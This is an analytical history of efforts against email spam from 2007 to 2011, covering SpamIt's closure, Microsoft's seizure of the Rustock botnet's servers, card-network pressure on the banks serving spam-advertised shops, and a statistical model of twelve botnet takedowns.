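SpamIt admitted spammers by invitation only. Between June 2007 and April 2010 it took in $92 million through 484 affiliates, according to McCoy and colleagues. Its weekly orders began to decline in mid-2009, more than a year before it closed. In 2010 the number of active affiliates fell by roughly 15 percent, and one large affiliate moved to the rival program RX-Promotion.

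In late September 2010 SpamIt replaced its home page with a notice, which Krebs on Security (2010) reproduced. The notice blamed growing attention and "numerous negative events" that it did not name, promised to pay spammers what they had earned, and asked them to move to other programs by 1 October. An anti-spam blog pointed to December 2009, when SpamIt could no longer take MasterCard payments. That same month a Russian magazine named the businessman it believed was behind GlavMed, SpamIt's sister program. A few weeks earlier, someone had briefly redirected the home page of SpamIt's forum to the website of Russia's security service, the FSB.

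The police acted publicly only after SpamIt closed. On 26 October, Moscow police announced a criminal investigation of Igor Gusev, whom they called a central figure in SpamIt, and said he had probably fled the country. Gusev's lawyer denied that he owned SpamIt, according to a New York Times report quoted in CircleID's *Global Spam Levels Drop Following Certain Events* (2010). Henry Stern of Cisco told eWeek that SpamIt had shut down voluntarily, probably before the publicity could turn into a legal problem, and complained that its owners were "basically getting away with it".

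SpamIt probably closed because of outside pressure. Its owners faced publicity, police interest and trouble with card payments all at once, and nobody outside the business knows which mattered most. The closure was not a takedown, because nobody seized SpamIt's servers or arrested its staff.

### Why estimates of the October drop ranged from 5 to 40 percent

Krebs on Security (2010) reported that by 4 October the security company M86 had recorded a fall in spam of about 40 percent since the start of the month, while McAfee had recorded 27 percent. Cisco's figure was 20 percent. *Spam Down 5 Percent Following Russian Investigation* (Liebowitz, 2010), which Kaspersky carried on its website, reported a fall of "as much as 5 percent".

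The lowest figure probably describes spam's share of email rather than its volume. Kaspersky's *Spam report* (2010) put that share at 77.4 percent in October, down from 81.1 percent in September, a relative fall of about 5 percent. If the amount of legitimate mail stayed the same, spam fell from 4.3 messages for every legitimate one to 3.4, a 20 percent drop in volume that matches Cisco's figure.

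Some of the drop that Kaspersky measured had causes other than SpamIt's closure. On 25 October, Dutch police began disabling 143 command servers of another botnet, Bredolab, and spam's share of email dipped to about 70 percent for four days. Before that dip, Kaspersky's average for October was 78.7 percent, which implies that spam volume had fallen about 14 percent since September. Spam had also been falling before SpamIt closed. In late August, researchers had shut down command servers of the Pushdo and Cutwail botnets, and Kaspersky's *A Short, Sharp Shock for Spam* recorded a 15 percent drop in volume in the second half of the month.

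The content of the spam is better evidence of the closure's effect than its volume. Cisco saw no advertisements for "Canadian Pharmacy", the brand of SpamIt's shops, after 4 October. Kaspersky found that pharmaceutical spam fell from 31 to 21 percent of all spam within a week in late September, as news of the closure spread. The Pushdo shutdown a month earlier cannot easily explain why advertisements for one brand disappeared.

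The companies disagreed about which botnet had cut back. M86 said it was Rustock, whereas McAfee said it was Pushdo and counted 45 percent fewer Pushdo-infected computers sending spam. A Russian source told Krebs on Security that Rustock's author was amused to see M86 attribute Pushdo's spam to Rustock. M86 rechecked its data and stood by them. Bradley Anstis of M86 thought that Rustock's operator had rented the botnet to SpamIt affiliates, many of whom had not yet joined another program. The same explanation could also account for a drop in Pushdo's spam.

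### The search for another paymaster

McCoy and colleagues described switching programs as easy. A spammer who owned a botnet could use the same botnet to advertise a different program's shops. Kaspersky's figures suggest that finding a program that paid as well was harder.

Advertisements for fake luxury goods more than doubled in early October, to about 20 percent of spam, but fell to around 5 percent by the end of the month. Advertisements for online casinos then rose to more than 15 percent in early November and almost vanished by December. Pharmaceutical spam began to recover in mid-October, fell again after the police announced their case against Gusev, and made up only 8 to 12 percent of spam in November and December. Kaspersky concluded that the substitutes for pharmaceuticals had earned too little. It had no sales figures to confirm this, but spammers would be unlikely to drop a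 product so quickly if it was selling well.

Rustock's operators had more to lose from SpamIt's closure than most spammers. The account used to pay for many of Rustock's servers also appeared in SpamIt's leaked records. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Hunting Rustock Controllers* (2011) traced it to three SpamIt affiliates who had all registered with the same contact number. Together they had earned nearly $2.14 million in commissions over three and a half years. Affiliates using the same three names earned only about $200,000 from RX-Promotion in 2010. By comparison, the main developer of Cutwail, who rented that botnet to other spammers, had made nearly $175,000 in SpamIt commissions, according to Krebs on Security's *Pharma Wars* (2012).

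### Rustock's pause at Christmas

M86's spamtraps caught no Rustock spam on 6 October, and its graphs showed Rustock's output collapsing over the rest of the year. But Symantec still attributed 44.1 billion messages a day, or 47.5 percent of all spam, to Rustock at the end of 2010. Perhaps the two companies were labelling different botnets as Rustock, as Krebs's source had suggested. They agreed that Rustock had gone quiet by the new year. Symantec figures in Krebs on Security (2011) show it sending less than 0.5 percent of the world's spam from Christmas Day.

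The infected computers were still receiving instructions from their command servers. M86 found that they were committing click fraud, automatically clicking on web advertisements so that somebody collects the fee an advertiser pays for each click. M86 then found the same clicks in its December records, hidden among the much heavier spam traffic, so the operators had been doing both and had stopped only the spam. A fall in spam volume can hide this kind of abuse, because the computers remain infected and continue to earn money for a criminal.

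*Rustock Botnet Revs Up Spam Levels* (Prince, 2011) reported that Rustock began spamming again on 10 January 2011 and within 24 hours accounted for 19 percent of all spam. Much of the new spam advertised Mailien's Pharmacy Express instead of Canadian Pharmacy.

Alex Cox of the security firm NetWitness thought the operators had taken a holiday. In BBC News' *Global drop in spam e-mail is 'short lived'*, Paul Wood of Symantec disagreed because sending spam is largely automated. He thought the owners had rented the botnet to new customers. Two much smaller botnets, Lethic and Xarvester, also stopped in the last days of December, which fits the holiday explanation. Kaspersky added that many infected computers are switched off over the New Year, but that cannot explain why Rustock stopped sending spam, since its computers were clicking on advertisements at the time.

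The change of shop makes Wood's explanation more likely, but it doesn't explain why, according to Symantec's figures, Rustock kept sending at full volume for 12 weeks after SpamIt closed and then stopped.

Whatever the reason for the pause, Symantec found no sign that police or anyone else had disrupted the botnet. More than a million infected computers were available to send spam, but they sent almost none for two weeks. The number of infected computers limited how much spam Rustock could send, but its operators also needed a reason to send it, which for most of them was a commission.

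Rustock never regained its earlier output. Symantec estimated that it was sending 13.8 billion messages a day when Microsoft seized it in March, less than a third of Symantec's estimate for the end of 2010. By those estimates, more Rustock spam disappeared between December and March than the seizure removed. Other spammers made up some of the difference. By late January, Kaspersky's measure of total spam had returned to its September level, and the company expected it to reach its summer 2010 level by May unless the police intervened again.

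### How Microsoft seized the command servers

Microsoft had taken control of another botnet, Waledac, in February 2010 by getting a court to hand over 276 domain names. That method would not have stopped Rustock, whose bots found their command servers using built-in network addresses, so Microsoft spent about six months preparing to seize the servers themselves.

Richard Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer, based the case on the Lanham Act, the American trademark law. The act lets a court order the seizure of counterfeit goods without warning their owner, and companies had used it against fake handbags and pirated DVDs. Rustock's spam advertised fake Microsoft lotteries and pills under the name Viagra, a Pfizer trademark. Boscovich argued that Microsoft could seize the command servers as infringing items because they probably held the templates for these messages. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor,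 objected in Krebs on Security (2011) that a hard drive may also hold data unrelated to the case. He wanted a separate legal procedure for botnets, with privacy protections.

On the morning of 16 March, marshals and Microsoft staff entered the premises of five hosting companies in seven American cities, according to Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011). They seized hard drives as evidence while the companies' internet providers cut off the command servers' addresses. Dutch police dismantled part of the network outside the United States. Spamhaus's Composite Blocking List recorded that Rustock's spam fell to practically nothing at 14:45 GMT.

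An American court order could reach nearly the whole system because only two of roughly a hundred command servers were abroad. The operators may have chosen American hosts to avoid suspicion, and this worked for a long time, with command servers lasting 251 days on average. One reseller in Eastern Europe had rented out about a third of the servers and received only two complaints about them, because command servers do not send spam themselves. Wholesale Internet in Kansas City had 16 on its network, and its chief technology officer said he had never heard of Rustock. Spamhaus and Shadowserver, another group that reports botnets, replied that they had sent the company several warnings.

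Microsoft also had to block Rustock's fallback, because Rustock, like Srizbi, could generate new domain names and try them in turn. The court gave Microsoft more than 1,500 of these names. Microsoft bought others, and China's computer emergency team helped block registrations in China. Buying names was expensive, as FireEye had found with Srizbi, so Microsoft asked domain registries to help it avoid buying more. In September 2011 the court ordered that tens of thousands of domains and network addresses stay disabled for two years, according to iTnews' *Microsoft passes Rustock evidence to FBI*.

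### Cleaning up the infected computers

The seizure left the malware on people's computers, and the infected computers kept trying to fetch instructions. Many now contacted servers that Microsoft controlled, so the company could count their network addresses. Microsoft (2011) reported 1,601,619 infected addresses in the week of 20 March and 702,860 in the week of 12 June, a fall of 56 percent. The number fell by 69 percent in India, which had the most infections, but by only 35 percent in the United States. One computer can appear under several addresses in a week, so these are not counts of computers. On the day of the seizure, the Composite Blocking List estimated that at least 815,000 computers were infected.

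Updated security software found the malware on many computers, and other users reinstalled Windows or ran removal tools, according to eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* (2011). Microsoft did not remove the malware remotely. If the decline was steady, the number of infected addresses halved about every ten weeks, so the operators had a smaller botnet to recover each week they remained locked out.

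Removing Rustock did not necessarily make a computer safe. Microsoft infected a test computer with a program known to install Rustock, and within five minutes the computer had downloaded a variety of other malware too. Some of the computers that stopped sending spam for Rustock could have been sending it for someone else.

### How much spam disappeared

MessageLabs measured a drop in spam from 52 billion messages a day to 33 billion within a week of the seizure, but its total for March was only about 2 percent lower. eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011) attributed the difference to the growth of other botnets, especially Bagle, which was sending 8.31 billion messages a day.

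The timing of the seizure better explains the small monthly change. The seizure came halfway through March, so even if spam had been steady at 52 billion before it and 33 billion after it, the month's average would have been about 42 billion. That is 2 percent below a plausible February average of 43 billion. The Composite Blocking List had observed that Rustock sent its spam in bursts, roughly every other day, and that the seizure came just as one was starting. The 52 billion figure may therefore have been unusually high. The 33 billion also already included Bagle's spam, so the small monthly change is not evidence that spam had recovered by the end of March.

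Commtouch's totals were about three times as high, but they cover a full year after the seizure. CircleID put Rustock's share of the earlier total at 30 billion messages a day.

| Measured by | Before the seizure | Afterwards | Fall | Rustock's own spam before the seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MessageLabs | 52 billion a day | 33 billion a day, one week later | 19 billion | 13.8 billion a day |
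| Commtouch | 150 billion a day | 94 billion a day, one year later | 56 billion | 30 billion a day |

By Commtouch's figures, the loss of Rustock's spam accounts for only a little over half of the year's fall, even if no other botnet replaced any of it. The 30 billion figure may also be too high for an average, since Microsoft used the same number for what Rustock could send at its busiest.

The fall seems to have come in two stages. Commtouch measured an average of nearly 119 billion spam messages a day in the second half of March, 31 billion below the old level and very close to Rustock's supposed output, although a Commtouch employee commenting under the first report of the takedown, in Krebs on Security (2011), said that the company's data showed no significant reduction. Spam fell by another 25 billion a day over the following year. The takedown cannot have directly caused this second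 fall, because Rustock had already stopped sending spam.

### Why spam did not recover as it had after McColo

Rustock was still inactive four months after the 2011 seizure, according to Microsoft (2011), although hundreds of thousands of computers still carried the malware. The most convincing explanation is that Microsoft had taken the servers and blocked the fallback domains, so the operators had no brief reconnection like McColo's in which to regain control of their bots.

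The permanent loss of a botnet doesn't by itself keep spam down. After the McColo shutdown, spam recovered without Srizbi because spammers rented other botnets. They had good reason to, since combined sales at GlavMed and SpamIt rose from $60.1 million in 2008 to $67.7 million in 2009. By March 2011 SpamIt was gone, so a spammer who lost a botnet had one fewer large customer and less reason to replace it.

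The loss of SpamIt is therefore a plausible reason why spam recovered after the McColo shutdown but not after the Rustock seizure. The case is far from complete, because spam partly recovered in January 2011, after SpamIt had closed, and Pharmacy Express was buying at least some of what Canadian Pharmacy had bought.

Arrests cannot explain why Rustock stayed offline. In July 2011 Microsoft was still offering $250,000 for information about the botnet's operators, and it had not caught them when it gave its evidence to the FBI in September (*Rustock Civil Case Closed*, 2011).

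The case for arrests looks stronger with Mega-D, which had returned after several takedowns. The FBI arrested Oleg Nikolaenko, its alleged operator, in November 2010, and in the following months Mega-D sent less than 5 percent of all spam, according to Security Today's *Even With Drop In Spam, Cybercriminals Gaining Ground* (2011). Analysts at M86 concluded that prosecutions would have a longer-lasting effect than takedowns. However, McCoy and colleagues found that Mega-D's operator had also been a SpamIt affiliate, with $308,000 in commissions. SpamIt had closed a month before the arrest, so Mega-D's later decline could have come from either the loss of that income or the arrest.

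Rustock's spam stopped within minutes of the seizure, and Canadian Pharmacy spam disappeared within days of SpamIt's closure, so the timing isolates these two effects. The further fall after March 2011 has no clear starting point. Commtouch attributed it to several takedowns and to prosecutions of spammers and the businesses they advertised. Trademark owners were also getting online pharmacies' merchant accounts closed during the same period, and worldwide spam totals cannot show how much each contributed.

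## Cutting off the banks that took spammers' card payments, 2010–2012

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies, and trademark owners began getting card networks to close the merchant accounts of shops that spammers advertised. Card sales of counterfeit software collapsed. Pharmacy programs lost accounts too, but they usually found another bank.

### How a card payment works

A card payment involves five parties: the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, the card network, the acquiring bank and the merchant. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani et al., 2012) describes how money moves between them. If a customer orders pills from a shop belonging to Mailien, the affiliate program that used Azerigazbank as its acquiring bank in 2010, the shop passes the card number and the price to Azerigazbank, which sends a request over Visa's network to the issuing bank. The issuing bank can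 check the amount, the country, the acquiring bank and a category code for the merchant's line of business. If it approves the request, it sets the money aside. Another message, typically sent about a day later, transfers the money to Azerigazbank.

The issuing bank's record of a payment identifies the acquiring bank. A test buyer whose card issuer cooperates can therefore find out which bank processes a shop's card payments, even if the shop hides its servers well.

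Customers can dispute a card charge many months after paying, and if the merchant has disappeared by then, the acquiring bank bears the cost. Because of this risk, banks classify some businesses, including online pharmacies and pornography sites, as high-risk, and many refuse them altogether. An ordinary shop might pay less than 2 percent of each sale for card processing, while a high-risk business might pay 10 percent or more.

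High-risk merchants also have to accept a holdback, money that the bank or payment company keeps in case of later losses. It is commonly 10 percent of revenue, kept for 90 to 180 days, and the merchant can lose all of it after a complaint of criminal activity. Mailien had orders of about $460,000 a month, so on those terms its bank would have held roughly $140,000 to $280,000 at any time.

A program that loses a merchant account may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars and spend weeks arranging a replacement, whereas a spammer can replace a suspended domain within minutes for a few dollars.

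### Three banks behind 95 percent of the spam studied

The case for payment intervention (getting sellers' merchant accounts closed) rests largely on *Click Trajectories*. Levchenko and colleagues collected three months of links from seven spam feeds and from infected computers they ran themselves. They sorted the advertised shops into 45 affiliate programs and brands selling pills, replica luxury goods or software.

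The team then tried to buy something from each major program. Issuing banks authorised 76 of the 120 attempts, and each authorisation identified the acquiring bank. The study reports 13 such banks, though its table lists 14. Three of them handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods, weighted by each program's spam volume: Azerigazbank, with over 60 percent alone, DnB Nord in Latvia, and a bank in Saint Kitts and Nevis.

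That 95 percent is a share of spam volume, not sales, and much of it comes from a few large customers. RX-Promotion and Mailien accounted for almost half of the spam volume studied, and both used Azerigazbank. That bank's share would have been high even if fifty other banks had been willing to take them.

Another four months of purchases gave better evidence that banks were scarce. Many programs changed banks during that time, but the researchers found only one bank they hadn't seen before, Bank Standard, which was also in Azerbaijan.

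The trade soon lost two of its three main banks but survived. In February 2011 DnB Nord closed nearly all its accounts for these merchants, and Azerigazbank stopped serving them at about the same time. GlavMed, RX-Promotion, Mailien and three other programs moved to Bank Standard together, probably because a single payment company arranged their accounts. Over two years, McCoy and colleagues saw 30 banks process payments for pharmacy and software programs, five of them only once or twice. So few banks were willing to take this business that moving was expensive, but there were always more than three.

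### Why domains and servers were weaker targets

Spammers' domains and servers were also concentrated among a few suppliers in late 2010, but replacements were cheap and plentiful.

| Resource | Largest supplier's share | Alternatives | Time and cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Almost 40% of spam-advertised domains | About 900 registrars for generic domains such as .com | Minutes, often under $1 in bulk |
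| Web server | Just over 10% of spam-advertised domains | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hacked computers | On demand, from about $30 a month |
| Acquiring bank | Over 60% of the spam volume studied | The few banks that knowingly accept high-risk merchants | Days or weeks, plus any holdback lost |

*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) examined two attempts to deny spammers domains. For much of 2007 and 2008, a domain ending in .cn, China's country code, cost one yuan, or 10 to 15 American cents, and spammers used them in great numbers. In December 2009 the Chinese registry began to require paper documents, and the lowest price rose to about $10. Spammers stopped registering .cn domains almost immediately. They used up their stock over the next six weeks and switched to Russia's .ru, and the volume of spam did not change.

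The other attempt began in September 2010, when the American registrar eNom agreed to act on reports from LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies. In spam sent up to the end of October, the researchers had found 1,223 pharmacy domains registered through eNom. eNom suspended 825 of them, but most of the suspensions came on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the end of October. The domains that Storm advertised in 2008 had stayed in use for less than six days on average, so suspending domains that late probably did spammers little harm. eNom had also registered only 9 percent of the pharmacy domains in the sample.

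Blocklists acted faster. *Empirically Characterizing Domain Abuse and the Revenue Impact of Blacklisting* (Chachra, McCoy and colleagues, 2014) compared SpamIt's leaked sales records with the times at which URIBL, a blocklist of domains found in spam, added SpamIt's domains. URIBL listed 88 percent of about 40,000 domains, most of them within 48 hours. The listed domains had earned an average of only $21 each before URIBL added them.

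Domains on the URIBL blocklist earned another $147 each after they were listed, or 87 percent of their revenue. The domains that URIBL missed earned about $1,900 each and 62 percent of the total. Mail filters used the blocklist to classify messages as spam, but people still bought from messages in their junk folders, which produced 20 percent of the sales that came through Hotmail and 40 percent of those through Yahoo Mail. Refusing the card payments would have stopped these sales even though filtering the messages did not.

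A stricter blocklist that stopped people from reaching a listed shop at all would have left only the first $21. The spammer's 40 percent commission on that is about $8. Domains cost between 10 cents and $10, so the spammer could still have afforded most replacements.

### Visa's new rules and the complaint process

Levchenko and colleagues had proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to banks known to serve spammers. They expected that pressuring the acquiring banks directly would be slow and would probably take longer than a program needed to find a new bank. Visa and the trademark owners pressured the acquiring banks anyway.

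Visa's new rules, which took effect in June 2011, classed online pharmacies as high-risk. To take on new high-risk online merchants, a bank had to have $100 million in equity capital and a good record in risk management. The rules also listed the unlawful sale of prescription drugs and the sale of counterfeits as examples of illegal transactions, and they raised the fines. From December 2011, payment companies and sales agents that handled high-risk merchants on a bank's behalf had to register.

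The complaint process came out of negotiations in 2010 between trademark owners, payment companies and the White House official responsible for intellectual property enforcement. To make a complaint, a trademark owner typically bought a counterfeit of its own product as a test and sent the evidence to the card network. The network traced the payment to the acquiring bank and told it to deal with the merchant or face fines, which grew with each further violation. As a last resort, the network could stop the bank from offering merchant accounts.

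In September 2011 the International Anti-Counterfeiting Coalition, a trade association, announced a central website for complaints. The coalition's members only had to report a shop, and the coalition, its contractors and the card networks did the tracing.

The process was cheap and, by banking standards, quick. A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars, and in all but a few of the cases that McCoy and colleagues followed, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

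### What programs did after losing an account

The researchers followed 25 pharmacy programs and 15 software programs for over two years. They tried to place 676 orders, and 429 went through. Trademark owners and financial companies also gave them the details of about 170 complaints, starting in November 2011.

PharmCash, a medium-sized pharmacy program, twice had to replace its bank accounts after complaints. In mid-November 2011 it had one account at the State Bank of Mauritius and another at TBC Bank in Georgia. Complaints named both accounts, and within two months both were gone. PharmCash opened a new account at each bank, lost those too after more complaints, and moved to the Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China.

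The table shows what happened to the researchers' next purchase from a program after one of its accounts went out of use. The number of accounts is in brackets.

| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint (141) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) | All, no complaint (185) | All, complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% | 36% | 10% |
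| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% | 18% | 21% |

These figures are good evidence that complaints drove programs away from their banks, but poor evidence that they drove programs out of business. Purchases failed permanently in 21 percent of cases after a complaint and in 18 percent without one, a difference of about one account among the 48. For pharmacies, permanent failures were rarer after a complaint, though that figure is based on only four accounts.

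The difference for software looks large, but it is based on six failures among 16 accounts. If complaints had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in nine.

The table may understate the damage because it counts accounts, not programs. A program that lost four accounts, replaced the first three and then gave up would appear as three moves and one failure, even if the complaints put it out of business. Moving was also expensive. McCoy and colleagues thought that programs probably forfeited the holdback at their old bank, and in many cases this could exceed $1 million.

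Some purchases may have failed only because the shop had recognised the researchers as test buyers. The accounts that drew no complaint are also an imperfect comparison, since Visa's new rules may have made banks nervous about those merchants too.

The data have other gaps. All the orders used Visa cards, which matters less because only a small minority of the programs could take MasterCard at any one time. The researchers placed few orders between April and August 2011, and they did not manage to buy from every program every month. Four of the five authors had also worked on *Click Trajectories*, so they were testing their own idea. Their conclusion that merchant accounts are "highly fragile to disruption" fits the software campaign much better than it fits the table as a whole.

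### Why software programs closed and pharmacies moved

One large software company led the campaign against counterfeit software. It complained about every program selling its products, and complained again whenever one opened a new account. Any bank that accepted such a program could expect trouble almost at once, so even banks that specialised in high-risk merchants had no reason to take one on.

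In late November 2011, the program OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's term for this kind of software. A message a week later that all the OEM programs had closed was slightly exaggerated, since at least two kept their accounts.

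The software programs were also very vulnerable because, early in the study, 13 of them depended on the same four banks, probably through a shared payment company. One of the four, Latvijas Krajbanka, was caught up in an unrelated Baltic banking crisis at about the time the complaints began, so the collapse can't be attributed to the complaints alone.

Pharmacy programs were bigger, more sophisticated and more profitable, and the complaints against them were less thorough. Some spread their risk across several banks. 33Drugs, for example, used accounts at four banks between July 2011 and January 2012, so losing one would not have stopped its sales. Mailien used one account at a time, which was cheaper, but the researchers' orders failed whenever it was changing accounts.

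The pressure still hurt pharmacy programs, and some of them closed. In March 2012 a pharmacy affiliate complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm" and that most programs had many declined and cancelled orders.

### How sellers adapted

Filing a complaint required a test purchase, so sellers tried to screen out test buyers. Fourteen pharmacy programs telephoned customers to confirm their orders. RxCashCow and 33Drugs asked for scans of driving licences and bank cards, or for card statements. Club-first, whose operator had complained on a forum about test purchases, began asking new customers for a prescription. A test buyer using a false name would have had to forge these documents.

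Real customers also disliked the demands. One affiliate wrote that sales to new customers had dropped to zero because people cancelled when they learned they had to send photo identification. Another said that only about 10 percent of orders went through. These are complaints rather than measurements, but in the profit formula for Storm's campaign, a tenfold fall in completed orders cuts the spammer's income by 90 percent.

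Other sellers filtered buyers without asking them anything. Some refused cards from particular banks, which forced the researchers to work with several card issuers. After losing a number of accounts, the program 4RX stopped offering Visa to visitors from the United States but still offered it to Europeans. A few programs sold only to existing customers. They gave up growth but could survive for a while on repeat sales, which had brought in more than a third of SpamIt's revenue.

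The two counterfeit-software programs that kept their accounts exploited the rule that only a trademark's owner could complain about its misuse. They removed the complaining company's products and went on selling counterfeits of other companies' software. Pharmacies tried something similar in 2012 by advertising the drug in Viagra under its generic name, sildenafil, which customers might not recognise.

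Sellers also lied about their type of business. In 2010, close to 90 percent of the researchers' pharmacy purchases carried a correct category code. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes as high-risk, sellers began posing as grocers or cosmetics shops, and by the summer of 2012 nearly 70 percent of pharmacy purchases carried a false code. One program that sold software took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. False codes would have weakened the proposal for American card issuers to refuse payments by category. But they also made accounts easier to close, because they broke the card network's rules regardless of whose products the shop sold.

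Programs that could no longer take cards tried Western Union, transfers from customers' bank accounts and cash on delivery. Some software programs tried PayPal and Bitcoin, by all accounts without success. At one large pharmacy program, card payments had brought in over 95 percent of revenue, so it had little business without them.

### How much of the fall in spam payment pressure can explain

Neither study measured how closing accounts affected spam volume. By Symantec's count, spam volume fell by two thirds between June 2010 and June 2011, but the timing rules out account closures as a major cause. Visa's rules took effect only at the end of that period, and the complaints that McCoy and colleagues followed began five months later.

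Banking trouble at SpamIt and RX-Promotion before the organised complaints began may have contributed to the earlier declines in spam. The complaints could have contributed only to later declines, such as the one Commtouch measured in the year to March 2012.

The most successful campaign targeted software shops, which accounted for only about 2 percent of the spam volume in the feeds that Levchenko and colleagues studied, compared with 93 percent for pills of all kinds. Closing every program that sold software would barely have reduced the worldwide total.

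Trademark complaints were aimed at counterfeiting and affected spam only incidentally. Trademark owners had less reason to complain about herbal pills, which were less likely to copy a brand. Spam for ZedCash's herbal brands made up about 13 percent of the spam volume studied in 2010. ZedCash later moved its payments to two Chinese banks and was still using them in 2012.

### Payment companies as regulators

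Payment intervention works quickly because card networks can ruin a business without going to court, and people object to it for the same reason. Levchenko and colleagues noted that the spammers' sales might not have been illegal in the countries where the banks were. Many spammers argued that their pills met a real need and that the West was protecting its own drug market. But trademark infringement is a fairly definite test, and only the trademark's owner could invoke it. Card networks could also cut off businesses in cases without those limits.

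A dispute in 2025 concerned legal products. In July, Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam, removed certain adult games. Another shop, itch.io, hid adult games from its listings and cited pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for merchants. The payment industry had itself come under pressure from Collective Shout, a group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls in media.

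Mastercard denied responsibility in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), saying it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game sites. It said it allows all lawful purchases and requires merchants to have controls against unlawful ones, including purchases of illegal adult content.

Valve disputed this in a statement to GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). It said that Mastercard had communicated with processors and acquiring banks but not directly with Valve, even though Valve had asked. When Valve told the processors that its policy was to sell games that were legal to distribute, they rejected this, citing a Mastercard rule and the risk to Mastercard's brand. A reader's comment under the article quoted the rule as covering any material "the Corporation deems unacceptable to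 sell". If the quotation is accurate, the rule goes well beyond unlawful purchases. TweakTown's *Mastercard's policies led to adult game censorship* reported that the processors had acted to avoid losing access to Mastercard.

Both companies' statements could be literally true. Mastercard may never have looked at a game, while processors that feared losing access to the card network applied its rule more strictly than it had asked. The complaints against counterfeit software had also relied on fear of the card network, which usefully made banks drop sellers that would otherwise have been profitable. In Valve's case, the same fear made a legal business lose products, and Valve had nobody to appeal to because no company accepted responsibility for the decision.

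The American government has since begun to discourage payment companies from refusing some customers. In March 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote to the heads of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard about reports that financial companies had refused customers because of their political or religious views. The FTC said the letters reminded the companies of their legal obligations to their customers. PayPal declined to comment and the other three did not immediately respond, according to American Banker's *FTC warns payment giants against political debanking*.

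The letters cite an executive order from August 2025. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC sends debanking letters to PayPal, Stripe, Visa, Mastercard* (2026) explains that the order also forbids financial institutions from refusing customers because they work in a lawful industry. The order might protect a seller of legal adult games, but it would not protect a seller of counterfeit software.

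## A statistical test of twelve botnet takedowns

The histories of McColo, SpamIt, Rustock and the banks all compare spam before and after an event. These comparisons can mislead because spam sometimes rose or fell sharply for no known reason, as when Rustock's spam dropped at Christmas 2010. *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2015) applied one statistical method to twelve events and found that only three left fewer machines sending spam six weeks later.

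### Counting machines instead of messages

The data came from a single spamtrap that received more than 127 billion messages from 440 million network addresses between January 2005 and December 2014. The researchers matched these addresses to 260 internet providers, which held over 80 percent of the major broadband markets in 60 countries.

For each provider and each week, the researchers divided the average daily number of addresses that sent spam by the number of customers, and called the result "wickedness". A provider with a million customers and 1,000 addresses sending spam on an average day has a wickedness of 0.1 percent. They averaged daily counts instead of adding up a whole week's addresses because one machine can appear under several addresses in a week.

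Worldwide, wickedness ranged from 0.00091 to 0.33 percent. It varied far more at individual providers, and at one in Pakistan it rose more than 800-fold in a single week of April 2011. Anyone comparing the weeks before and after a takedown could easily mistake a spike like that for its effect.

### How the model works

The researchers used an autoregressive model, which predicts a value mainly from its own recent past. It predicts each provider's wickedness from the previous week's figure and a few facts about the provider. If providers do consistently better than predicted just after a takedown, the model credits the takedown. The formula for one provider in week t is:

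**ln W(t) = β₀ ln W(t−1) + β₁ ln R(t−1) + β₂ ln G(t−1) + β₃ ln E(t) + β₄ P(t) + β₅ ln D(t) + ε**

- W is the provider's wickedness.
- R is an estimate of the malicious traffic reaching each of its customers.
- G is the average wickedness of other providers in the same region.
- E is the country's gross domestic product per person.
- P is the average number of steps from the provider to other networks.
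- D measures how many connections the provider has to other networks.
- ε is whatever the other terms fail to predict.

The βs are weights estimated from the data. The natural logarithm, ln, makes the model work with proportional changes, which suits a quantity that can vary a thousandfold. Up to December 2010, β₀ was 0.994, so the best guess for a provider was roughly the previous week's figure. The model accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the data, but only 58 percent without the previous week's figure.

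To measure a takedown, the researchers added a term for the week it happened and for each of the next six weeks:

**γ₀B₀ + γ₁B₁ + … + γ₆B₆**

B₃, for example, equals 1 if the takedown happened three weeks ago and 0 otherwise. Each γ is the gap between actual and predicted wickedness on the logarithmic scale, and e^γ − 1 converts it into a percentage change. To get the total change over the whole period, the researchers added the γs before converting them. They counted a γ as zero if it was not statistically significant.

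In the first week after McColo's disconnection, wickedness fell by 17.4 percent, so γ₀ is ln 0.826, or −0.191. After six weeks it was 44.6 percent above its level before the disconnection, so the γs add up to ln 1.446, or 0.369. The later weeks must have contributed the difference of 0.560, a rise of 75 percent from the first week's level. If nothing else had changed, a provider with 1,000 machines sending spam before the disconnection would have had 826 after the first week and 1,446 after six.

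### What happened after each takedown

In the table, "cut off" means that someone disconnected the infected computers from their command servers without seizing the servers. Three pairs of events were too close together for the model to estimate their effects separately, so the second row of each pair gives the combined effect.

| Event | Date | Method | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
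| McColo | November 2008 | Cut off | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Mariposa | December 2009 | Command servers taken over remotely | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| Waledac | March 2010 | Cut off | Not significant | −3.5% |
| SpamIt | October 2010 | Closed by its owners | Not significant | +6.1% |
| Bredolab, with SpamIt | October 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock | March 2011 | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
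| Coreflood, with Rustock | April 2011 | Cut off | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Kelihos | September 2011 | Cut off | +6.4% | +31.6% |
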